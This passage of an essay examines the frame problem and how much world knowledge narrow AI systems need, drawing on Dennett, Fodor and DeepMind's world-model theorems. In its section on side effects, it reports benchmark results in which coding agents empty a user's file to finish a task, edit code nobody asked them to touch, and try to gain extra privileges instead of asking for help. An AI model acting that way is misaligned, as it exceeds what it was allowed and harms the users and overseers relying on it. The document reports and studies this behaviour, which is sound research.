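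These logics had their own problems. *Frame Problem* (Lormand, 1998) describes a well-known case in which Fred is alive, someone loads a gun, time passes, and someone fires the gun at Fred. The system assumes by default that living creatures stay alive and that loaded guns stay loaded. It could equally conclude that Fred probably dies or that the gun somehow became unloaded during the delay. Logicians needed a principled reason to prefer the first conclusion, and they have proposed several. Raymond Reiter kept to classical logic and avoided most frame axioms by making strong assumptions, such as that the programmer knows every possible cause of a given kind of effect. Lormand calls such assumptions "hugely and implausibly bold".

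The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved". That seems right, as long as someone has already chosen the actions and properties to include. Reiter's assumption that every possible cause of a change can be listed is reasonable for painted blocks in a room, but a hospital could not list every possible cause of an antibiotic shortage.

Choosing which properties to count is difficult. Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. A logician can write this change in one line, and it doesn't threaten the technical solutions. But inertia is a good default only for sensible properties, and the logic doesn't determine which properties are sensible.

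### Dennett's robots and the spoon in the teacup

The best-known version of the wider problem is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's story about three robots in *Cognitive Wheels*. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but does not work out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb out along with the battery.

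Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of its plans before acting. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, then starts a proof about how often the wheels will turn, but the bomb explodes before it finishes. The designers teach the third robot, R2D1, to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off again while R2D1 sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore.

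Each robot has the knowledge it needs but fails to use it. Dennett supposes that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its action, including a probability of 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon as it moves. It still has to find that number among all the others before the bomb explodes. Dennett writes that "a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff" unless it can find the right knowledge at the right time. Broad knowledge is therefore not enough for good decisions, though it may still be necessary.

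The encyclopedia's example is a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard and must then update its stored facts. The cup has moved, along with any spoon that was resting in it, but the teapot's location and the room's temperature haven't changed. A simple robot could check each of its facts in turn, but one with anything like human knowledge would have to check an enormous number every time it turned a motor.

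Most symbolic AI programs use what Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program updates the facts that an action directly concerns and assumes the rest stay the same. For the teacup, it changes the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard. This takes little computation and is usually correct, but it fails to record that the spoon moved too. A programmer can add a rule that things move with whatever holds them, which would have saved R1. Dennett worried that each such patch tends to create new difficulties, and that nobody knows how many patches are enough.

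### The regress of contexts and the appeal to heuristics

Limiting the robot to relevant facts is difficult because relevance depends on what the robot is doing. If it is making tea, it matters that someone can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now bare. A programmer could write a separate list of relevant facts for each context, but the robot would then have to recognise which context it was in. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to "a regress of contexts", because the robot could recognise a context only by picking out relevant features of the situation, and which features are relevant depends on some broader context.

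The regress is less of a problem for a narrow system, because its designer can stop it by specifying the task in advance. A robot designed only to make tea doesn't have to work out that this is its task. The approach fails when the household needs something else from the robot, or when making tea turns out to be the wrong thing to do.

McDermott's other answer was that people overlook things too. A novice chess player has all the information she needs to foresee the loss of her queen, and still loses it. So perhaps a robot needs only decent heuristics, rules of thumb that limit how much it considers. Fodor replied that deciding where to set that limit raises the original question about relevance. He described the frame problem as an engineer's view of Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking.

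His reply also applies to the library that Samuels used to defend general reasoners. A web search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody has to think to search for those two words. Good indexing makes it quick to retrieve a fact once the reasoner has a reason to look for it, but it doesn't explain where that reason comes from.

Fodor's reply remains a strong objection to anyone who claims to have explained how people find what is relevant. One recent candidate for such an explanation was active inference, a popular framework that some of its supporters present as a theory of all cognition. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) concludes that the framework's account of relevance fails, and that every other framework in cognitive science has failed too. Fodor's reply is a much weaker objection to building a system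 that finds relevant facts, because an engineer can use a method that works without being able to explain why it does.

### Whether philosophers changed the question

McDermott and Hayes protested that the philosophers' problems had nothing to do with the original one. Lormand agrees, and calls the philosophical objections "merely superficially related" to it. Dennett had admitted as much and apologised to McCarthy and Hayes for taking over their term, but he thought that solving the narrow problem might only push the difficulty somewhere else.

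The sceptics are right about the history. R1 did not fail for lack of frame axioms. A logic with default inertia and no rule about objects on wagons would make the same mistake, because it would assume that the bomb stays where it was. Solving the 1969 problem therefore does not solve Dennett's, so the success of the technical solutions is no reassurance to someone who wants to deploy a robot. Lormand himself accepts that somebody must meet the philosophers' challenges if we are to understand human thought as computation, but he thinks that fairly ordinary AI techniques, such as heuristic search, may be enough.

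Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the wider frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" think and act with sensitivity to what is relevant in context. His definition doesn't mention logic or stored sentences, so it covers a neural network as well as R1D1.

### Why fixed microworlds escape

A microworld is a domain in which the set of facts that could matter is fixed and known in advance. Chess is one, since a move changes what is on at most four squares and the weather outside has no effect on which moves are legal. The early robot Shakey, at the research institute SRI, worked in surroundings so bare that it could go through all its frame axioms. The designers of such programs decide beforehand what is relevant by leaving everything else out, so the programs don't have to work it out themselves.

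A puzzle is a microworld because people agree about what to leave out. McCarthy discussed an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. He imagined a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge and, when told there is no bridge, proposes a helicopter. The solver has misunderstood what a puzzle is, but such suggestions would be useful at a real river, because real tasks rarely come with such an agreement.

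Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank tried to enlarge the microworld by giving programs "frames" or "scripts", which are stereotyped descriptions of common situations. With a good script, a program checks the relevant facts and treats the rest as normal. Dennett acknowledged that such programs coped well with ordinary situations and with variations that their designers expected. When something stranger happened, they could not recover, and a designer had to add a provision for that case. Similarly, a hospital might add a field for factory closures to its ordering program after the first bad shortage, but that field will not help when a refrigerator fails.

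A task can extend beyond its microworld even when everything in it is artificial. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on ServiceNow, a business software system, with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows running in the background. In their example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee whose security clearance covers both, and the software reports success. But one workflow lowers the clearance of anyone who holds more than three items, which triggers a second workflow that removes items that now exceed the employee's clearance. The agent sees none of this. Giving agents a log of every change to the database raised the success rate by as much as seven times.

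People wrote all of those rules, so in principle someone could have listed them for the agent. The agent's microworld was too small because its tools showed only part of the system. The logs helped a great deal, but Gupta and colleagues note that in real companies such logs are costly and slow and often require a higher level of access. This is a problem for anyone who restricts an agent's access as a safety measure, because the restriction can also keep the agent from seeing the harm it is doing.

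Designers can also tell a narrow system to stop and ask a person when something unusual happens. Dennett's remarks on surprise suggest that this will work only when events contradict the system's predictions. To be surprised, he writes, "you have to have expected something else". A program that predicts antibiotic use can flag a week in which use doubles, but it makes no predictions about factories, so it won't flag a factory closure until deliveries stop.

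### What language models have changed

A large language model learns from a vast body of text rather than from hand-written frame axioms or scripts, so whatever ability it has to pick out relevant facts comes from training. According to Wheeler, Dreyfus thought the frame problem arose partly from assuming that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour, and programs with explicitly stored facts were the obvious example. Language models don't look up facts in a list of sentences, so the old arguments about databases don't establish how well they find relevant facts, but researchers can test that directly.

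*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) gave 13 models the role of a city guide. The prompt lists ten facts, including a broken-down car, a building that could collapse at any moment, delayed trains and mimosa in bloom. A user wants to go to the library, and the model must say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore. It must then handle a closed path near the café and a further train trip to a museum. Each model answered five times, and a grader scored each answer out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The small open models averaged between 0 and 28.

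These scores are weak evidence. Oka used one scenario and no human raters, and the only grader was GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested. The prompt includes no map, so nobody can say which route is best. More seriously, the prompt lists ten numbered facts for the model to sort. That is much easier than what Dennett's robots had to do, which was to find the one fact that mattered among everything they knew.

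A question that spread on social media in February 2026 is a better test because it leaves out the important fact. Someone wants to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. He has to drive, since the car must be there. The man who posted the question tried four chatbots, and all of them told him to walk. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that people discussing the post online soon brought up the frame problem.

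Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a correct answer to this question proves little, because a model might have thought about the car or might always say "drive". They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden constraint and reverses the right answer. One pair replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Dennett had proposed much the same test for intelligence when he asked whether he would still have made his midnight sandwich if he had been told the turkey was poisoned.

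Their measure, selectivity, is

*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>,

where *p*<sub>A</sub> is how often a model chooses the action that the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and *p*<sub>R</sub> is how often it chooses that action when the constraint is absent. A model that always says "drive" scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Five of the results were:

| | Constraint applies (*p*<sub>A</sub>) | Constraint absent (*p*<sub>R</sub>) | Selectivity (*S*) |
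|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The best of the ten models did about as well as people, although the human score is inflated because the same ratings determined which questions to keep. The models' most common mistake was to apply a constraint that didn't exist, but they also missed real constraints of the car-wash type fairly often. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

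Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open models. A person who realises that the car has to be there will say "drive" at any distance. Six of the models preferred walking when the car wash was close and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need for the car made them somewhat more inclined to drive, but distance still affected their answers. The seventh model answered correctly mainly because it had little preference for walking to begin with.

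Models often fail to use knowledge that they have. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that rest on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. The best of 12 models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight did so less than 30% of the time. Wu and colleagues then took cases in which four models had noticed the problem but gone along with the request, and asked about the bare fact without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the answers were correct. The models had already noticed the problem in those cases, so this result is less surprising than it sounds and tells us little about the cases in which they noticed nothing.

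Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong model had failed, so their percentages don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. A short instruction to check whether the task was feasible raised scores considerably. But every request contains a trap, so a model that treated everything as a trap would score very well. When Li and colleagues told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing, its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53 because it began inferring constraints everywhere. In their main test of prompts, only one of the 12 comparisons showed a reliable improvement, and it was small.

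### Side effects of completed tasks

R1 rescued its battery, so it would pass a test that checked only for that. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei et al., 2026) tests for the same pattern in agents that write and run code. In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another, without adding them twice if it is run again. The agent prevents the duplication by emptying the original file. On 150 such tasks, leading agents did what the user asked 95% of the time, but only 37% of the time without causing the specific harm being tested for.

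Chen and colleagues built these tasks by changing the wording until a weaker agent caused harm, and then kept the best examples, so the 37% is no guide to everyday work. It does show that stronger agents often make the same mistakes as weaker ones. Two other benchmarks found related problems. Coding agents in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tended to act before reading the code their changes depended on, and in up to 59% of cases they altered code nobody had asked them to touch, though they nearly always left public interfaces intact. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, one agent used up all the machine's storage to keep its task moving.

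It is hard to tell how many of these failures come from misjudging what is relevant. The agent that emptied the file wrote the command to do so, and presumably could have predicted the result. Perhaps it didn't take into account that the user might want the file, or perhaps it did, but training had led it to put finishing the task first. *OSWorld 2.0* supports the second explanation, since it reports that stuck agents tried to gain extra privileges instead of asking for help, which a better sense of relevance would not prevent.

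### Whether finding what is relevant takes broad knowledge

Learned systems can often find what is relevant. On a less controlled set of questions that Li and colleagues put to 14 models, the models' answers respected the hidden constraint 84% of the time on average, and developers have released stronger models since. This is much better than one would expect from Fodor's pessimism or Dreyfus's regress, though an agent with access to a company's files needs to do better than 84%.

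None of these experiments supports the separate claim that they can do this *without broad knowledge*. Every experiment used language models trained on text about nearly everything. Oka's smallest models did worst, and they probably know fewer facts, but they also follow instructions badly, so either could explain their scores. Wu and colleagues' results don't show that knowledge is unimportant either. A model that knows slotted spoons leak may fail to use that fact, but a model that never learned it can catch the problem only by luck or by flagging every request as doubtful.

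These tests require broad but ordinary knowledge, such as the weight of a couch, what happens at a car wash, and the fact that a copy shop may be unable to certify a document. None of it would help anyone make a virus. A developer could therefore try to give an ordering program plenty of common sense and no virology, and accept worse decisions in the cases where virology matters. Fodor's claim that any fact might turn out to be relevant implies that there will be some such cases, but it provides no way to estimate how many. A hospital would need that estimate to choose between the safer program and the more knowledgeable one.

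## How much of a world model a task requires

An agent that can achieve many different multi-step goals in an environment must have learned to predict how that environment responds to its actions. Researchers at Google DeepMind proved this in 2025. Their theorem relates the agent's capability to how accurate its knowledge has to be, which Fodor's argument does not do. But the theorem concerns knowledge of a single environment, which can be as small as a chessboard, so it leaves more room for narrow AI than its conclusion might suggest.

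The term "world model" has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) includes any learned representation of an environment that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions, and the representation need not capture every aspect of the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at DeepMind, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a world model gives the probability, accurate to within some margin, that each action taken in each state leads to each possible next state. Under this definition, a program that tracks where the chess pieces stand but can't predict what a move will lead to has no world model.

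### Environments, goals and failure rates

A very small version of the hospital's ordering job has states such as "the shelf is low" and "the shelf is full", and actions such as ordering from supplier A, ordering from supplier B, and waiting. Suppose that if the program orders from supplier A when the shelf is low, the chance that the shelf is full the next morning is 0.7. That number is one of the job's transition probabilities.

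Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the transition probabilities never change, which matters a great deal for a hospital.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into sequences, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal's depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

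An agent with failure rate δ achieves every goal up to depth *n* with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any agent could reach. For example, if the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. This definition assumes nothing about how developers trained the agent, how it works inside, or whether its choices are rational.

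### How choices reveal what an agent knows

The proof depends on goals with two incompatible halves. Suppose an observer tells the hospital's agent to order from supplier A ten times, each time when the shelf is low, and offers it two ways to succeed. If its first action is to wait, it succeeds when at most *k* of the ten deliveries arrive by the next morning. If its first action is to order from supplier B, it succeeds when more than *k* arrive. The first action has no effect on supplier A and serves only to show which half the agent has chosen. Since the agent can't make supplier A any more or less reliable, it should choose the likelier half:

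| *k* | Chance that at most *k* arrive | Chance that more than *k* arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

The best possible agent chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is 6 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 7. The observer sees it switch at 7, subtracts a half, divides by ten, and gets an estimate of 0.65, which is close to the true 0.7. More attempts would make the estimate more precise. The observer can recover all the transition probabilities without looking inside the agent by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state.

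An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but not very far from the right one. With a failure rate of 0.1, the agent still has to switch at 7 in this example, because it would lose more than a tenth of its chance of success by switching anywhere else. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

In general, if *P* is the true probability of a transition, the observer's estimate satisfies

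error ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Each attempt uses two sub-goals and the opening signal uses one, so these depths correspond to five and fifty attempts. An agent that can handle only the shallower goals may have a poor estimate of the probability. Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a tenth of the best agent's chance of success must still estimate the probability to within 0.07 if it maintains that ratio up to depth 901.

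The formula requires agents to know much less about rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, then at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 the error can reach 0.015, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. Limiting the error to 0.001 would require goals about 22,000 sub-goals deep. Richens and colleagues likewise conclude, in general terms, that agents with limited horizons need only sparse models of the more common transitions. This is a problem for the hospital, because an agent can satisfy the theorem by knowing the ordinary weeks well, without ever having learned how often factories close.

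### The experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. They then queried the agents with goals up to depth 600 and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

At the greatest depth, the average error was 0.155 for the agents with the least experience and 0.031 for those with the most. Each action could lead to at most five states, so the possible outcomes had an average probability of at least 0.2, which makes 0.031 a fairly small error. Deeper questions hardly reduced the error for the least experienced agents, which was already 0.171 at depth 10, presumably because the observer was accurately recovering beliefs that were wrong.

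Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about the failure rate. The recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate expected from the formula. This is encouraging because real agents usually do well at most goals of a given kind and very badly at a few.

The experiment shows that an observer can recover an agent's world model from its behaviour alone. It does not show that capable agents acquire world models, because the researchers built each agent around one and had it plan with that model. A test on agents trained without an explicit model would be more informative.

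### Immediate goals and small sets of goals

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero, so it gives no limit on the error. A better proof would not supply one, because a second theorem shows that even a perfect "myopic" agent's behaviour gives no information about the size of any transition probability. A myopic agent is one whose goals must come true immediately after its first action.

Suppose the hospital's only goal is a full shelf tomorrow. If supplier A delivers overnight 90% of the time and supplier B 80%, the agent should order from A. It should do the same if the figures are 20% and 10%. If the suppliers are equally reliable, either choice is optimal, whatever the figure. The agent needs to know which action is best for each target, but it doesn't need the probabilities that would let it plan several steps ahead. Many tasks people give narrow systems have this one-step form, such as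 labelling a scan or picking the more likely of two diagnoses.

But the paper also gives a reason to doubt that training an agent only on simple tasks will keep its knowledge narrow. The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every goal up to some depth, but for each transition the proof uses only *n* goals, all variations on the ten deliveries. Richens and colleagues conclude that there are sets of simple tasks such that any agent that learns them has enough knowledge in principle to achieve any goal in the same environment. They suggest this could explain why large models develop abilities that nobody trained them for.

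A developer therefore can't assume that training on a few tasks produces knowledge that is useful only for those tasks. The hospital's agent might learn only to bet on deliveries and thereby gain all the knowledge it needs to deplete the shelf's stock on purpose. It would still have to work out a plan from that knowledge, and it would gain the knowledge only if its training tasks determined the probabilities. An ordinary ordering job with one fixed goal is unlikely to do that.

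### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often choose partly at random, and they rarely see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

If an agent chooses at random, an observer can recover its world model only if its failure rate is below one half. An agent that picked its half of each goal by flipping a coin would always have at least half of the best possible chance of success, and an observer would learn nothing from its choices. Below that limit, the recovered model is less accurate. For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and fifty attempts, the error can be as large as 0.12 instead of 0.07.

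Cifuentes explains that the extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. An agent that can't see how full the shelf is can act at random and, since nothing penalises delay, will sooner or later have ordered from supplier A ten times at the right moments. Its only real decision is the first one, for which it needs to know the probability. It may even achieve the goal without knowing that it has. But if the goals referred to what the agent can see, and every state looked the same to it, it could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for delay might also make the result false. A pharmacist who can't see inside a factory has both problems, because she must rely on indirect signs and her patients can't wait.

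*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) uses bets on future observations to study hidden states. An agent that bets well on average must distinguish in memory between any two histories that call for different predictions. But even-money bets show only which outcome the agent considers more likely, so two agents can make identical bets while assigning different probabilities. Varying the odds reveals those probabilities, much as varying *k* does in the delivery example.

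Cifuentes also shows that the agent can be much less general than the original theorem assumes. Goals with only two alternatives are enough, whereas a goal like "at most seven of ten" includes a separate alternative for every possible order of successes and failures. For example, suppose a perfect agent would rather aim for 21 punctual deliveries in a row than for one late delivery, but would rather aim for one late delivery than for 22 punctual ones in a row. These two comparisons are enough to show that the chance of a punctual delivery is about 0.9, since 0.9<sup>21</sup> is just above 0.1 and 0.9<sup>22</sup> is just below it.

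### Models that are accurate only in places

Most agents are good at some things and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an imperfect agent chooses its actions from its current state and goal alone, without memory, no bound below 1 on its failure rate holds at every goal depth. Small shortfalls can compound. An agent with 99% of the best possible chance at each of 100 repeated sub-goals has only about 37% of the best possible chance of completing them all.

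This is consistent with the original theorem, which assumes competence only up to a stated depth. But it weakens a consequence that Richens and colleagues drew from the theorem, that an agent with any failure rate below 1 must have an arbitrarily accurate world model if its goals are deep enough. An imperfect agent without memory will at some depth stop meeting the theorem's standard of competence, so the theorem will no longer apply to it.

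Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For each transition they construct goals whose best chance of success depends on that probability and no other. The agent's choices imply a range in which the probability should lie, and if the true value falls inside the range, the transition passes. For a failure rate below one half, the error on a certified transition is then at most

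1 / [2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δ*P*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2δ).

The table compares the largest possible errors for a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1:

| Depth | Original theorem | Agent that may choose at random | Certified transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

An error of 0.59 provides no information, since a guess of 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5. Certification gives the best result at moderate depths, but its second term doesn't shrink as goals get deeper, so the original formula eventually gives a better result.

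An important limitation of the method is that it needs the true probability as an input. An auditor who knows, from a simulator or past records, that supplier A delivers 70% of the time can check whether the agent acts accordingly, but she can't use the test to find out whether the agent is right about something she doesn't know herself. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to remove the requirement. They also prove that behaviour alone isn't enough where an agent performs badly, because one can always construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent.

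In one of their tests, an agent had to navigate a 625-cell maze. When the researchers put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. This agent, too, planned with an explicit model estimated from limited experience, so the test confirms that certification can separate the well-known parts of that model from the rest.

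This may be the most encouraging result in the group for advocates of narrow AI. The agent could do a long task well with a model that was accurate along the route and wrong elsewhere. A hospital could likewise accept an ordering program whose model is accurate for its main suppliers and poor for those it never uses. The hospital would have to make sure that the program never depends on those other suppliers, but it would depend on them during a shortage.

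### General goals in a small environment

The word "general" in *General agents contain world models* refers to the range of the agent's goals, not the size of its environment. A chess program would be general in this sense if it could pursue any goal set for it on the board, such as losing its queen early and still winning, or moving its king to the far corner. It would need an accurate model of chess, including how its opponent tends to reply, but no knowledge of chemistry. So the paper's theorem doesn't rule out a system with narrow knowledge in a microworld, where designers have fixed in advance what can matter.

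The theorem also doesn't determine how much the environment includes. It gives the minimum an agent must know once the designer has decided that. In the small version of the ordering job, the states are stock levels. If supplier A's factory closes, the chance of a delivery falls from 0.7 to zero, and the assumption that probabilities never change is false. The designer can fix this by adding "factory open" and "factory closed" to the states, but the agent must then learn how often factories close and reopen.

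A program can also do a job well without being the kind of agent the theorem describes. A hospital's ordering program doesn't need to be able to arrange for exactly seven of ten deliveries to be late. In an ordinary year, the single rule "order 200 vials whenever fewer than 50 remain" might keep the shelf stocked nearly as well as anything could, and it contains no probabilities. The theorem applies only when people want an agent to accept many different goals, or when one job involves many, as a pharmacist's does.

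An agent also doesn't have to use the model that an observer can recover from its behaviour. An enormous table that listed the best next action for every goal and situation would count as a perfect agent. An observer could work out the transition probabilities from it, although nothing in it predicts or plans. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

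They see a safety benefit in this. Overseers who don't understand an environment could extract a model of it from a capable agent, then use the model to check that agent's plans. But anyone else who could ask the agent enough questions could extract the model too, which could be dangerous if the environment is a virology laboratory.

### Acting well without a good model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued the opposite, that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from a constant loop of sensing and acting, with no internal representation of the environment. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the success of systems trained without an explicit model has largely seemed to support him. Their theorem implies that such systems must have learned a model implicitly if they are competent at enough long goals. But their result about immediate goals means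 Brooks's argument can still hold for many tasks, because a robot that only has to turn away from the wall in front of it needs no transition probabilities.

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published what they took to be a proof that anything that controls a system well has to be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. That response can be the same in every state. For example, a paperweight keeps papers on a desk by doing the same thing in every wind, so it would be odd to call it a model of the wind.

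*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) also reports complaints that Conant and Ashby defined "model" and "good" too loosely and that their proof doesn't clearly establish their claim. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) get a version of the theorem to hold by treating the model as something an outside observer attributes to the system. Their version applies widely, but the model it guarantees may be trivial. This is how they account for the many artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. The DeepMind theorem improves on both earlier theorems because an observer can check the recovered transition probabilities and could find them wrong.

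Experiments on trained networks show that a system can perform well with a poor world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used New York taxi records to create millions of routes through Manhattan, written as turn-by-turn directions. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn without showing them a map. Almost every turn the networks suggested was legal, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time between places it had not seen paired before.

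The map that researchers reconstructed from a network's directions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors could not explain this, because adding the same number of errors to correct directions produced a much better map. Drivers at the same intersection with the same destination have the same options, whichever route brought them there, but the networks failed to treat such routes as equivalent. On a test of this, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, while the real map would score 1.

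Counting legal moves can miss this because many situations allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

The poor maps mattered as soon as something unexpected happened. When 1% of turns were random detours, the share of the shortest-route network's routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%, and with detours at 10% of turns it fell below 10%. A network trained on random wandering still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half the turns were detours. It had also scored much better than the others on most tests of its map, though it recognised only about half the cases where two routes led to the same place. The results were similar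 in the board game Othello, where a network trained on championship games failed immediately after unexpected moves, while one trained on artificial games kept playing almost perfectly.

These results fit the DeepMind theorem better than they may seem to. The shortest-route network was competent at only one kind of goal, so the theorem doesn't require it to have a good map. It could do its job without one until a detour changed the task. The networks trained on more varied situations, even pointless ones, had more accurate models and coped better with surprises. Training on expert examples worked less well, presumably because experts seldom get into strange positions.

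A later experiment tested whether accurate prediction leads to deeper understanding. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them with laws of force that also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's laws should have done this easily. Instead, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed for each sample of solar systems.

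A system that only has to predict orbits can use Kepler's rules and doesn't need Newton's laws. That supports the idea that narrow tasks need only narrow knowledge. But the researchers also found that networks with a stronger tendency to learn in line with the true model did better on new tasks that depended on it. The evidence comes from fairly small networks. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the orbit model as about the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and notes that the reason for its failure was unclear. Also, no one can act on a planet in these simulations, so an orbit predictor is not an agent in the theorem's sense.

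Giving a system an explicit world model doesn't make it robust either. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested several learned models that planners use to choose actions. For most of them, success rates dropped sharply after even mild changes from training conditions in what the system saw. The size of a model's prediction errors was also a poor indicator of whether its plans would succeed.

### New goals and new environments

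The theorem about goals covers an agent that is given a new task in a familiar environment. An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), covers an agent that must do a familiar task after its environment has changed, which requires the agent to know more.

"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" (Richens and Everitt, 2024) analyzes an agent that observes part of its environment and makes one decision, with a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Something then changes the environment from outside, for example by fixing a variable at a new value or adding noise to it. If the agent would make the best decision after every change in a large set, its decisions are enough to work out a complete causal model of the variables that influence the payoff, including which cause which. If its decisions are only nearly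 best, they give an approximate model, which may leave out weak causes. When the loss in payoff is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. An accurate causal model is also enough to find good decisions after such changes, so it is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of adaptability.

Suppose influenza admissions and antibiotic use tend to rise in the same week. An agent pursuing a new goal in an unchanged hospital needs to know only how often the two occur together. But if the hospital introduces a rule that cuts unnecessary prescriptions, antibiotic use will fall and influenza admissions won't, and an agent can't predict that without knowing which causes which. Richens and colleagues use an abstract example of this kind to show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals, because almost any set of transition probabilities for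 two things that change together is compatible with causation in either direction.

A program that labels scans does not need transition probabilities, according to the theorem about immediate goals. But labelling is also the kind of decision that Richens and Everitt analyse. If the labels have to stay correct after the hospital buys a different scanner or starts to see different patients, the program must partly model how disease and equipment produce an image. A narrow task can therefore require more knowledge as its surroundings become less stable, even if the task itself stays the same.

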